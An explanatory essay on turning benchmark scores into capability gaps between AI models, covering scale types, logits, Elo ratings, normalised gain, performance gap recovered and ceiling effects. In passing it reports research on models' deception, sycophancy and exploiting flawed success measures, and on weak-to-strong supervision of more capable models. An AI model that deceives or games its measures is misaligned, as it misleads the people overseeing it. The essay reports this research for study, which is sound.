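# Measuring the gap between AI models: what score differences assume about the scale

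## What is a capability gap, and why is its size hard to state?

A capability gap is a number meant to express how much more capable one AI model is than another. Most such numbers start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The usual score is the share of the set that the model gets right. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning. FrontierCode 2.0 has programming jobs, and the mark depends on whether the software's maintainer would accept the model's change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines these two benchmarks with seven others in a weighted index.

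A score of this kind is the percentage of tasks a model gets right, so it lies between 0% and 100%. The number of tasks in a percentage point depends on the size of the test. On HLE-Diamond, one point is ten questions. The hard subset of CritPt, a science test in the same index, has only 40 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 2.5 points.

People subtract scores mostly to compare models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its index, GPT-6 Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. It also reported that the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) had widened from 3 points to 12. That month, the front page of another testing company, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, showed Gemini 4 Argon at 68.90%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 67.04% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.13%. Both the size of a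 gap and which model leads depend on the set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra is 7 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's index and almost 6 points behind it on Vals AI's.

Researchers also subtract scores to measure progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. According to the group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the pace changing in April 2024. Comparing these rates assumes that a point gained by recent models is worth the same as a point gained by much weaker ones.

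Forecasts also depend on what score differences mean. If a score rises from 40% to 50% to 60% in successive years, a forecaster may extend the straight line and expect 90% three years later. Two years after that, the same line reaches 110%, which is above the maximum possible score.

### Scales of measurement

Whether a one-point difference always represents the same amount depends on the kind of scale, a subject psychologists argued about long before AI models existed. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured. It debated for seven years without agreeing, mostly over what "measurement" means. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale the committee had used as its example, responded with a classification that textbooks still use. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946)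 sorts scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On an *ordinal* scale, the numbers give only an order. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral and any other numbers in the same order would work as well.

On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, one unit means the same amount everywhere, but the zero is a convention. Going from 10 °C to 20 °C is half as large a rise as going from 20 °C to 40 °C, and it is still half as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 36 degrees. Ratios of the readings themselves do not carry over. The number 20 is twice 10, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. The only changes that preserve an interval scale are multiplying every value by a positive constant and adding a constant, which is how Celsius is converted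 to Fahrenheit.

A *ratio* scale has a true zero as well, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Lengths and periods of time are ratio scales, and so is absolute temperature, on which 20 °C is about 293 kelvins and 10 °C about 283, a ratio of 1.035. (Stevens had a further type, the nominal scale, for numbers that serve only as names, like those on football shirts.)

A monotone transformation is a rescaling that keeps the order of all the values. Examples include squaring positive numbers and taking their square roots or logarithms. Suppose three models score 36, 50 and 64, so both gaps are 14 points. Squaring the scores gives 1,296, 2,500 and 4,096, which makes the upper gap larger (1,596 against 1,204). Taking square roots instead gives 6, 7.07 and 8, which makes the lower gap larger (1.07 against 0.93). If these were one developer's models from three successive years, progress would look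 steady on the original scores, accelerating on the squared scores and slowing on the square roots.

These changes of scale keep the models in the same order, but they alter the sizes of the gaps and can change which of two gaps is larger. They can also change which model has the higher average. Suppose model A scores 10 and 90 on two tests and model B scores 45 and 52. Model A has the higher mean, 50 against 48.5, but if we take the square root of each score, model B does, 6.96 against 6.32. Stevens made the general point that a median keeps its place under every order-preserving change, while a mean does so only under linear changes, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

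A gap that contains another is larger on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. For example, the distance from 36 to 64 always exceeds the distance from 36 to 50. When two gaps lie in different parts of the range, which one is larger can depend on the scale.

### What kind of scale is a benchmark score?

As a count of questions answered correctly, a score is on a ratio scale, so a model with 600 correct answers has exactly twice as many as a model with 300. Stevens put counting first among the ratio scales. But *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later table of his, from 1959, that lists counts under ratio scales and raw scores under ordinal scales, next to the hardness of minerals. This looks like a contradiction, because a raw score is a count.

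The type of scale a number is on depends on the question someone is asking and on what else they know. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) describes a raffle at a reception where guests received tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival. The winning number was 126. One guest checked it against her own ticket, using it as a name. She then looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. One of the two statisticians who wrote the paper held number 56 and concluded that he had arrived too early to win, using it as a rank.

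(Percentages are awkward even before anyone asks about ability. As Velleman and Wilkinson point out, they have a bound at each end and so fit none of Stevens's types: you can't add 10 to every score when one of the scores is 95%.)

People usually use benchmarks to learn how good a model is at mathematics, programming, or thinking in general, and nothing guarantees that this ability is proportional to the score. Jo and Wilson (2026) write in *Position* that evaluators present scores as direct measurements of capability, although scores are only evidence about it. Interpreting that evidence requires some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. They argue that nearly all AI evaluations adopt such a theory without stating it. When evaluators average correct answers, they treat every question as equally informative.

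In *General capability*, an essay on whether there is any good vertical axis for plotting AI progress, Lewis (2026) distinguishes two steps: from the measurement to the thing measured, and from there to what people care about. Both steps can be loose if the aim is only to rank. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. Stating the size of a difference requires both steps to be very tight, and it would be absurd to conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at maths. The steps are sometimes tight enough, as when a runner who takes twice as long over 100 metres is roughly half as fast. But most abilities are not like sprinting, and Lewis gives two contrasting cases that could lie behind the same curve of scores. With an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters, since anything less is useless.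 With scientific breakthroughs, the first few percent may be the transformative part and the rest a bonus.

Statisticians have objected to this argument for decades. Velleman and Wilkinson accept that scale types are a useful idea but object to using them to decide which calculations are allowed. They cite John Tukey's argument that instruments often have small calibration errors that vary along their range. Strictly, such an instrument doesn't give an interval scale, but anyone who kept only the order of its readings would throw away most of what it recorded. That seems right, so it is too quick to dismiss scores as merely ordinal. But we still need to know how large the distortion is. For a thermometer, other thermometers and a physical theory help us work that out. It is much less clear what would help for mathematical ability, which is why it matters whether any test could show that a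 scale has equal units.

### Odds, logits and the logistic curve

Tukey also imagined a miscalibrated postal balance that ranks parcels correctly by weight but gives the wrong weights. The sensible response is to transform the readings until they behave simply. Many analysts treat percentages the same way, most often using a transformation based on odds.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1−p). A model that gets 75% of questions right has odds of 0.75/0.25 = 3, or three right answers for each wrong one. Odds have no upper limit, but they are lopsided because all scores below 50% have odds between 0 and 1. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds removes this asymmetry and gives the *logit*, ln(p/(1−p)). The logit is 0 at a score of 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and has no limit in either direction.

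At 50% the odds are 1 and the logit is ln 1 = 0. At 73% the odds are 0.73/0.27, about 2.7, and the logit is 1. At 88% the odds are 0.88/0.12, about 7.3, and the logit is 2. Each further logit multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.72.

| Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.14 | −2 |
| 27% | 0.37 | −1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1 |
| 88% | 7.4 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | 3 |
| 98% | 55 | 4 |

The scores in the table are rounded to the nearest percentage point, and the odds are exact powers of e. Equal steps in logits correspond to very unequal steps in score. Going from 0 to 1 logit raises the score by 23 percentage points, while going from 3 to 4 raises it by only about 3. The logit has no finite value at 0% or 100%.

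Run the conversion backwards, from logits to scores, and it traces the *logistic curve*, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For x = 1 this is 1/(1 + 0.37), which gives back 73%. The curve is S-shaped: nearly flat at the bottom, steepest at 50%, nearly flat again at the top. The paper behind Epoch AI's index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), uses it to connect scores with an underlying capability that nobody observes directly:

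score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score climbs. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With α set to 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%. The paper's reason for using an S-curve is that benchmark scores tend to roughly follow one as developers use more computing power and as time passes. That is decent evidence for an S-shaped curve, but weaker evidence for the logistic curve in particular, and the number of capability units between 88% and 95% depends on the exact curve.

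### Elo ratings

The same curve underlies the ratings of chess players. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the Elo formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%. Only the difference enters the formula, so 1,200 against 1,000 gives the same forecast as 2,800 against 2,600. The formula is the logistic curve in different units, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points.

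*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied the Elo rating system used in chess to language models. Two anonymous models, drawn at random, answer the same user, who votes for the better answer, and these votes replace chess results. The zero and the unit of such ratings are conventions, as they are for Celsius. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) explains that the Arena multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range familiar from chess, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". A model rated 1,500 is therefore not one and a half times as good as a model rated 1,000.

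If the model behind the formula fits, a difference in Elo has a definite meaning that a difference in percentage points lacks, because each lead corresponds to a particular chance of winning the next vote. In chess, where being good is nearly the same as winning, that chance may be all anyone wants to know. Lewis doubts that this carries over to other kinds of ability. A model that beats its rival in 999 coding contests out of 1,000 has odds of 999 to 1, but hardly anyone would conclude that it is about a thousand times better at coding.

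Suppose one model improves from 20% to 30% on HLE-Diamond and another improves from 89% to 99%. Which gain is larger depends on the scale. Each model answers 100 more questions correctly, so the gains are equal in number of correct answers. In logits, the second gain is more than four times the first (2.5 against 0.54). Relative to the starting score, the first gain is larger, an increase of half compared with about a ninth.

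## Which formulas turn two scores into a gap, and what does each assume?

Four formulas cover most of the ways people turn a pair of scores into a gap. Here a is the weaker model's score and b the stronger model's, both as fractions between 0 and 1:

- Absolute gap: b − a
- Log score ratio: ln(b/a)
- Log error ratio: ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))
- Logit gap: ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

The absolute gap is one score minus the other, and multiplying it by 100 gives percentage points. The log score ratio compares success rates. A model that solves twice as many tasks as another is ahead by ln 2, or 0.69, whether the scores are 5% and 10% or 40% and 80%. The log error ratio compares failure rates, with the weaker model's rate as the numerator so that the result is positive. A model that fails half as often as another is ahead by 0.69, whether the failure rates are 40% and 20% or 2% and 1%. The logit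 gap compares odds, which are successes divided by failures, so it equals the log score ratio plus the log error ratio.

### Gaps that add up

If model B is ahead of model A, and model C is ahead of B, most people expect the two gaps to add up to the gap between A and C. Otherwise a developer's yearly gains wouldn't sum to its total gain. Percentage improvements don't add up this way. Going from 20% to 30% is a 50% improvement, and going from 30% to 60% is a 100% improvement, but going from 20% to 60% is a 200% improvement, not 150%.

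As an equation, the requirement is that for any three scores

d(a,c) = d(a,b) + d(b,c)

where d is the gap. Mathematicians call this Sincov's equation, after D. M. Sincov, who studied it in 1903. Sahoo (2009), in *Stability of A Sincov Type Functional Equation*, gives the general solution:

d(a,c) = f(c) − f(a)

Here f can be any function. Gronau (2014) points out in *Translation equation and Sincov's equation* that the logician Gottlob Frege had already published this solution in 1874.

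To prove this, let r be any fixed score and let f(x) be the gap from r to x. Since gaps add up, f(c) equals f(a) plus the gap from a to c, so the gap from a to c is f(c) − f(a). Choosing a different r would add the same constant to every value of f, and the constant cancels in the subtraction.

So using a gap that adds up in effect means converting each score to f(score) and then subtracting. This makes sense only if f is an interval scale. If a higher score always means being ahead, f must increase with the score, so it is a monotone transformation. Sincov's equation doesn't restrict f any further, because every increasing f satisfies it. For the four formulas above, f(p) is p, ln p, −ln(1 − p) and ln(p/(1 − p)).

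Statements such as "three times as capable" also need a scale. If B is three times as capable as A, and C is twice as capable as B, then C should be six times as capable as A. *Sincov's inequalities on topological spaces* (2018) gives the corresponding result for ratios that multiply along a chain. Unless all the ratios are zero, each must equal one value of f divided by another, for some function f that is never zero. Taking logarithms of positive ratios turns them into gaps that add up, which is why three of the four formulas contain a logarithm.

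A gap does not have to be additive; it can depend on the pair of scores in some other way. Normalised gain and performance gap recovered are two popular measures of this kind. But a chart of progress needs a vertical axis, and reading distances off that axis means using some f.

### What one more percentage point is worth

The slope of f measures how much one more point adds to the gap at each score. For the absolute gap, the slope is 1, so a point adds the same amount everywhere. For the log score ratio, it is 1/p, so a point gained at 10% adds nine times as much to the gap as a point gained at 90%. For the log error ratio, it is 1/(1 − p), so a point gained at 90% adds nine times as much as a point gained at 10%.

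At a score of p, the logit has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 1/p + 1/(1 − p). The slope is lowest at 50%, where it is 4, and rises to about 11 at 10% and 90%, and about 101 at 99%. A small gain at 99% therefore changes the logit about 25 times as much as the same gain at 50%.

The table applies each formula to three improvements of ten percentage points. The last two rows are less common alternatives.

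| Gap | 20% → 30% | 50% → 60% | 89% → 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Log score ratio | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Log error ratio | 0.13 | 0.22 | 2.40 |
| Logit gap | 0.54 | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| Probit gap | 0.32 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Cohen's h | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Each row has its own unit, so values can be compared only within a row. By log score ratio, the rise from 20% to 30% is the biggest of the three, almost four times the rise from 89% to 99%. By log error ratio, the rise from 89% to 99% is 18 times the rise from 20% to 30%.

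Log gaps are easier to picture as ratios. A model that goes from 20% to 30% solves 1.5 times as many tasks (e to the power 0.41 is about 1.5). A model that goes from 89% to 99% makes one eleventh as many errors (e to the power 2.40 is about 11), and its odds of success rise from about 8 to 99, a factor of 12. The fall in errors accounts for 96% of the logit gap between 89% and 99%, while the rise in successes accounts for three quarters of the gap between 20% and 30%. The logit gap is therefore close to the log error ratio for scores near 100% and close to the log score ratio for scores near 0%. Analysts have to move scores of exactly 0% or 100% slightly inwards to keep the logit gap finite.

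The *probit* also stretches both ends of the scale. It converts a score into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution (the bell curve), so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Probits and logits are nearly proportional over the middle of the range, but logits stretch the ends more. The rise from 89% to 99% is 4.6 times the rise from 20% to 30% in logits and 3.5 times in probits. Choosing between the two therefore means assuming how much the ends should be stretched.

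*Cohen's h*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, uses f(p) = 2 arcsin(√p). Its slope, 1/√(p(1 − p)), is the square root of the logit's slope, so f stretches the ends of the scale less than the logit does and stays finite at 0% and 100%. The curve evens out random error, which for a score on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n) and shrinks towards both ends. Multiplying this error by the slope cancels the part that depends on p, so the error in f is about 1/√n at any score, or roughly 0.03 on a test of 1,000 questions. On a test of a given length, equal values of h are therefore about equally easy to distinguish from random error. This is useful for planning how many questions a test needs, but how easy a gap is to detect has no obvious connection with how capable a model is.

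### Counting failures instead of successes

A tester can report the same results as failures, so that models scoring 89% and 99% have failure rates of 11% and 1%. The absolute gap (ten points), the logit gap (2.50), the probit gap and Cohen's h all keep their size and only change sign. But the log score ratio changes in size from 0.11 to 2.40, because applying it to failure rates gives the log error ratio. The tester could therefore correctly report either an 11% rise in successes or a 91% fall in failures.

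A form keeps its size under this recount when the slope of f is the same at p and 1 − p for every p. Whether this property is desirable depends on the test. If a test checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, one laboratory may publish the refusal rate and another the compliance rate, and it would be odd if that choice changed which of two improvements was larger. Medical researchers face the same choice when they report either survival or death. On a mathematics test the labels are less arbitrary, and someone may have a good reason to care about proportional changes in right answers but not in wrong ones.

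### Normalised gain

Physics teachers have used one of these scales since the 1990s without calling it a scale. Many courses give students the same multiple-choice test in the first week and the last. Raw gains are hard to compare, since a class that starts at 70% can't gain 40 points. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, divided each class's gain by the largest gain open to it:

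g = (post − pre)/(1 − pre)

This is the *normalised gain*, g. Teachers commonly describe it as "the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned," according to *Normalized gain* (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016). A class that goes from 20% to 60% has g = 0.5, and so does a class that goes from 60% to 80%.

The formula is about errors. Subtract g from 1 and what remains is (1 − post)/(1 − pre), the share of the original wrong answers that are still wrong at the end. The log error ratio is the logarithm of that same fraction turned upside down, so

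g = 1 − exp(−log error ratio)

Normalised gain and the log error ratio therefore rank any set of improvements in the same order. For the three improvements in the table, g is 0.125, 0.20 and 0.91. But g can't exceed 1, and its values for successive periods don't sum to its value for the whole period. A class that goes from 20% to 60% in the autumn and from 60% to 80% in the spring has a g of 0.5 in each term, but 0.75 for the year. The log error ratio is 0.69 in each term, and these sum to 1.39, the ratio for the year.

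Hake collected results from 6,542 students in 62 introductory mechanics courses at high schools, colleges and universities. Most students had taken the Force Concept Inventory or its predecessor, which test understanding of force and motion. The 14 traditional courses, which relied on lectures, labs with set procedures and exams with routine problems, had an average g of 0.23. The 48 "interactive engagement" courses, in which students worked actively and got immediate feedback from each other or instructors, averaged 0.48. Hake concluded that the interactive courses were on average more than twice as effective at teaching basic concepts.

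The direction of that result is hard to doubt on these data, because all 14 traditional courses had a g below 0.3 and 41 of the 48 interactive ones were above it. Hake had asked for results at talks and on mailing lists, and noted that this favours courses with good results. "More than twice" is less solid because it depends on the formula. Dividing the average g of the interactive courses, 0.48, by that of the traditional ones, 0.23, gives 2.1. Converting both averages to log error ratios gives 0.65 and 0.26, which makes the interactive courses 2.5 times as effective.

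Hake supported g with data from classes whose average pre-test scores ranged from 18% to 71%. Classes that started higher tended to have smaller raw gains (a correlation of −0.49) and higher final scores (+0.55), but g was almost uncorrelated with the starting score (+0.02). That seemed to make g a fair way to compare well-prepared and badly prepared classes.

Later data didn't support it. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, used scores from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and found a correlation of 0.43 between g and the class's starting average. They also tested *Cohen's d*, which divides the raw gain by the standard deviation of the students' scores, and found no reliable correlation with the starting average. The choice of measure affected whether courses appeared to help men more than women.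 In the 43 courses compared, men gained more than women in 33 by g, but in only 22 by Cohen's d. Men had started with higher averages in 41 of the 43. Nissen and colleagues concluded that g is biased in favour of groups that start high and isn't suitable for comparing groups.

They also discussed problems with the formula itself. Some researchers calculate g for each student and then average the results. A student who starts close to full marks and then does worse can get a value as low as about −32, while nobody can get more than 1, so a few such students can pull down the average for a whole class. Because g is a ratio of differences in raw scores, it also assumes that raw scores form an interval scale.

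Defenders of normalized gain, g, have answered several of the criticisms. Coletta and Steinert (2020) replied to the case against it in *Why normalized gain should continue to be used*, and Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) supported it with a model of learning in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used*. In their model, the final score is Y = X + (1 − X)F, where X is the starting score and F is the student's rate of learning, so g equals F. They also argue that measurement error alone can create a correlation between g and the pre-test. Burkholder and colleagues had questioned whether class gains can be averaged at all, arguing that they follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Coletta (2023) disputed this in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*.

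A correlation with the starting score is weak evidence of bias. Both Hake and Nissen et al. expected a good measure to be unrelated to where students start. But students who already know some physics may learn more in a term than those who don't, and then a good measure should correlate with the pre-test. Finding out would require a measure of learning that doesn't already depend on a choice of scale, which Cohen's d doesn't provide. With one standard deviation for all courses, it is just the absolute gap in a different unit, so the ten-point rises in the table are all equal again. With a separate standard deviation for each course, the gaps are no longer additive.

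AI researchers use Hake's g under other names. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce faults in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the facts). They scored each method by its "closed fraction", the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score that the method covers. They then took the geometric mean over several benchmarks, so a method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark unimproved. Across ten faults, the winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the distance. On a single benchmark, closing 26% would leave 74% of the failures, and closing 96% would leave 4%. The larger improvement is 3.7 times the smaller by closed fraction and 10.7 times by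 log error ratio.

### Performance gap recovered

Normalised gain uses a perfect score as its upper reference point. A related measure uses the score of another model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how well people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and studied a stand-in for the problem, in which a small model supervises a large one. They trained a small model on correct answers, used its imperfect answers to train a large model, and for comparison trained the large model on correct answers too. This gives three scores: the weak supervisor's, the student's, and a ceiling for what the student could have reached. They defined *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, as

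PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the answers of a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training method encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions.

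PGR depends on the scale, even though it is a ratio of two gaps and the unit cancels. Take a supervisor at 60%, a student at 80% and a ceiling of 95%. In points, the student has recovered 20 out of 35, a PGR of 0.57. In logits, the three scores are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, and the PGR is 0.39. The log score ratio gives 0.63 and the log error ratio gives 0.33. The same experiment can therefore be reported as recovering "more than half of the gap" or "a third of the gap". The disagreement is this large because the ceiling is near 100%, where the scales differ most. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling is 70%, the PGR is 0.50 in points and 0.48 in logits.

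Some statements about PGR hold on every scale. Whether it is negative, zero, one or above one depends only on the order of the three scores, which no monotone transformation can change. The measure is still in use, for instance in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), and at least one later result holds on every scale. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, which makes the PGR negative whether the scores are in points or logits.

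For values in between, it helps to try more than one scale. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared human researchers with AI agents at finding better ways to train the student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a test of judging which chat replies people prefer. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days. If the supervisor had scored 60% and the ceiling had been 95%, the PGRs in logits would be 0.14 and 0.92, so the agents would still be far ahead. Their lead does depend on the setting. One of their better methods had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise.

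PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling is small, and no change of scale would fix this. If the supervisor scores 80% and the ceiling is 82%, one point of noise in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5. Wen and colleagues chose their pair of models partly because the gap between them was large. A reader who sees only the PGR can't tell whether that gap was 35 points or 2, so it's worth printing the supervisor, student and ceiling scores next to it.

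### Matching the form to a purpose

Sincov's equation doesn't determine f, but a particular use of the score may. Suppose a firm gives a model 1,000 separate jobs, each worth the same amount when done correctly. Any rise of ten points means 100 more jobs done correctly, so the absolute gap is the right measure. This holds even if every failure costs a fixed sum, because total profit is still a linear function of the score. It doesn't hold when the jobs differ in value, and a benchmark's easy tasks may well be worth less than its hard ones.

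The log error ratio is appropriate when people will accept only a limited number of failures, as with Lewis's autopilot. If the firm can tolerate ten failures a month, it can give about 91 jobs to a model that succeeds 89% of the time and 1,000 to a model that succeeds 99% of the time. The second workload is 11 times the first, which matches the ratio of the failure rates. Under the same limit, a model at 20% can take 12.5 jobs and a model at 30% can take 14.3, so the improvement between those two hardly matters.

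The log score ratio suits a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ, whose logarithm is n ln p. The log score ratio between two models on the whole chain is therefore n times their log score ratio on one step. Over ten steps, going from 89% to 99% per step raises the chain's success rate from 31% to 90%, a factor of 2.9. Going from 20% to 30% per step multiplies the chain's success rate by 58, but the chain still succeeds only about six times in a million.

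So even with a chain, the right form depends on the question. Someone might ask how many steps a model can string together before its chance of finishing drops to a half. For a model that succeeds at 89% of steps, the answer is about 6, and for a model at 99% it is about 69. Those lengths differ by a factor of nearly 12, close to the ratio of the error rates and nowhere near the ratio of the success rates. (Real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and go back, in which case neither calculation is quite right.)

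The logit gap is the natural measure for contests between two models. It is based on the tasks that both models attempt and exactly one solves. If the weaker model's success rate is a, the stronger model's is b, and their failures are independent, then the stronger model wins such a task with probability proportional to b(1 − a), and the weaker model with probability proportional to a(1 − b). The ratio of these probabilities is the ratio of the models' odds of success, and its logarithm is the logit gap. A model at 60% wins 1.5 of these tasks for each one it loses to a model at 50%, while a model at 99% wins about 12 for each one it loses to a model at 89%. Those leads are about 70 and 435 Elo points.

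Independence is a strong assumption, since models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. In the extreme case, the model at 60% solves everything the model at 50% solves and more, so it wins every task that only one of them solves, however small its lead in logits. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) calculated all four forms from scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro and fitted them to outcomes between pairs of models. The average R² (the share of the variation that a fit accounts for) was 0.66 for the log score ratio, 0.64 for the logit gap, 0.61 for the absolute gap and 0.57 for the log error ratio, with a spread of about 0.13 between individual fits.

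## What do ceilings and floors do to a gap?

Suppose one developer's model always leads a rival's by 1 logit, and both models improve by 1 logit a year. In percentage points, the lead triples within two years and then shrinks to almost nothing.

| Year | Follower | Leader | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 28.0% | 15.5 |
| 2 | 28.0% | 51.4% | 23.4 |
| 3 | 51.4% | 74.2% | 22.8 |
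| 4 | 74.2% | 88.7% | 14.5 |
| 5 | 88.7% | 95.5% | 6.8 |
| 6 | 95.5% | 98.3% | 2.8 |

The follower is exactly one year behind throughout, but the lead in points changes. It is largest, at 24.5 points, when the two scores are equally far from 50% (37.8% and 62.2%), and it is only 3.1 points when the follower scores 95%. Someone who saw only the first three rows would wrongly conclude that the leader was pulling away, and someone who saw only the last three, that the follower was catching up.

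A ceiling effect is the loss of visible differences near the top of a test, and a floor effect is the same loss near the bottom. Other formulas distort the same constant lead in other ways. As the follower's score rises from 5% to 95%, the log score ratio falls steadily from 0.92 to 0.03, so the follower seems to be catching up. Over the same range, the log error ratio rises steadily from 0.08 to 0.97, which makes the leader seem to be pulling away.

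The table takes for granted that logits are the right scale, which may be wrong. But any S-shaped curve produces the same rise and fall, so a shrinking lead near 100% is weak evidence that anyone is catching up. Anyone who judges from such scores whether Chinese models are closing in on American ones has this problem. A harder test can help. If both models score near 50% on it and the lead is 20 points again, the ceiling probably caused most of the earlier shrinkage. (The harder test may also measure a slightly different ability, so this isn't conclusive.)

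### Soft and hard limits

Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, define these effects by analogy with the speed of light. In relativity, two speeds of half the speed of light combine to 0.8 of it, and adding any speed to the speed of light leaves it unchanged. They call a value of this kind an essential maximum. Measurement theory shows that a scale with an essential maximum always has some increasing function f that turns its values into numbers that add up normally. For speeds, f is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh. The logit is the same function in different units:

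ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2 artanh(2p − 1)

The theorem guarantees that a suitable f exists, but not that f is the logit. Physics has a rule for combining speeds, but there is no comparable rule for combining two amounts of mathematical ability.

An essential maximum is a soft limit. Scores get closer together as they approach it but keep their order, so the right transformation f would spread them out again. A hard limit replaces every value beyond it with the limit itself. For example, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kg shows 150 for everyone heavier, and no transformation of the reading can recover the difference between 160 kg and 180 kg.

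A benchmark's ceiling is soft if its questions range from easy to extremely difficult, because two strong models will still differ on the most difficult ones. The ceiling is hard if even the most difficult question is easy for both models. Both then get full marks, and the test shows only that their abilities exceed what it can measure.

Analysts often handle a hard limit with a Tobit model, which assumes a shape for the full distribution, usually a normal curve, and estimates the missing part from the rest. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor* tested this on simulated before-and-after measurements with a known average change. With samples of 50 and equal spread before and after, the ordinary difference in means understated the change by 14% when a tenth of the scores were at the ceiling, by 28% when a fifth were, and by 38% when three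 tenths were. Tobit estimates fitted by maximum likelihood were within about 2.5% of the true change. However, the simulated data followed a normal curve, as the model assumed, and real scores may not.

*Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure*, a study of older patients with spinal fractures, uses a common convention in health research that a scale has a ceiling effect if more than 15% of people get the highest possible score. This works badly for benchmarks, where a whole generation of models can score between 96% and 99% without any of them reaching 100%. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead counts a benchmark as saturated according to how many leading models score within a set distance of its maximum. One benchmark in its collection is saturated with a distance of 2 points, three with 5 points, and six with 10 points.

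### When the limits are not 0% and 100%

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses blindly gets about 25%. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, each with probability c of being right. Its expected score is p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the usual correction for chance:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

With a guessing rate of c = 0.25, correcting for guesses turns scores of 30% and 40% into 6.7% and 20%. The logit gap between the two models rises from 0.44 to 1.25, so the uncorrected scores understate it by almost two thirds. Near the top of the scale, the correction hardly changes the gap. Scores of 90% and 94% become 86.7% and 92%, and the logit gap rises from 0.55 to 0.57.

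The correction assumes that a model either finds the right answer without guessing or picks at random from all four options. A model that can rule out two wrong options and guesses between the other two is right 50% of the time, so the correction counts part of its ability as luck. A model can score below 25%, by bad luck or because the wrong options are plausible, and then its corrected score is negative and has no logit.

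Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. For a test with a ceiling of u, the logit becomes ln(p/(u − p)). Two models at 90% and 94% are then 1.65 logits apart, three times the 0.55 logits we get with a ceiling of 100%. The gap is larger because, out of 100 questions, the models lose 10 and 6 marks, but each loses 5 of them to errors in the key, so the weaker model made five mistakes and the stronger model made one.

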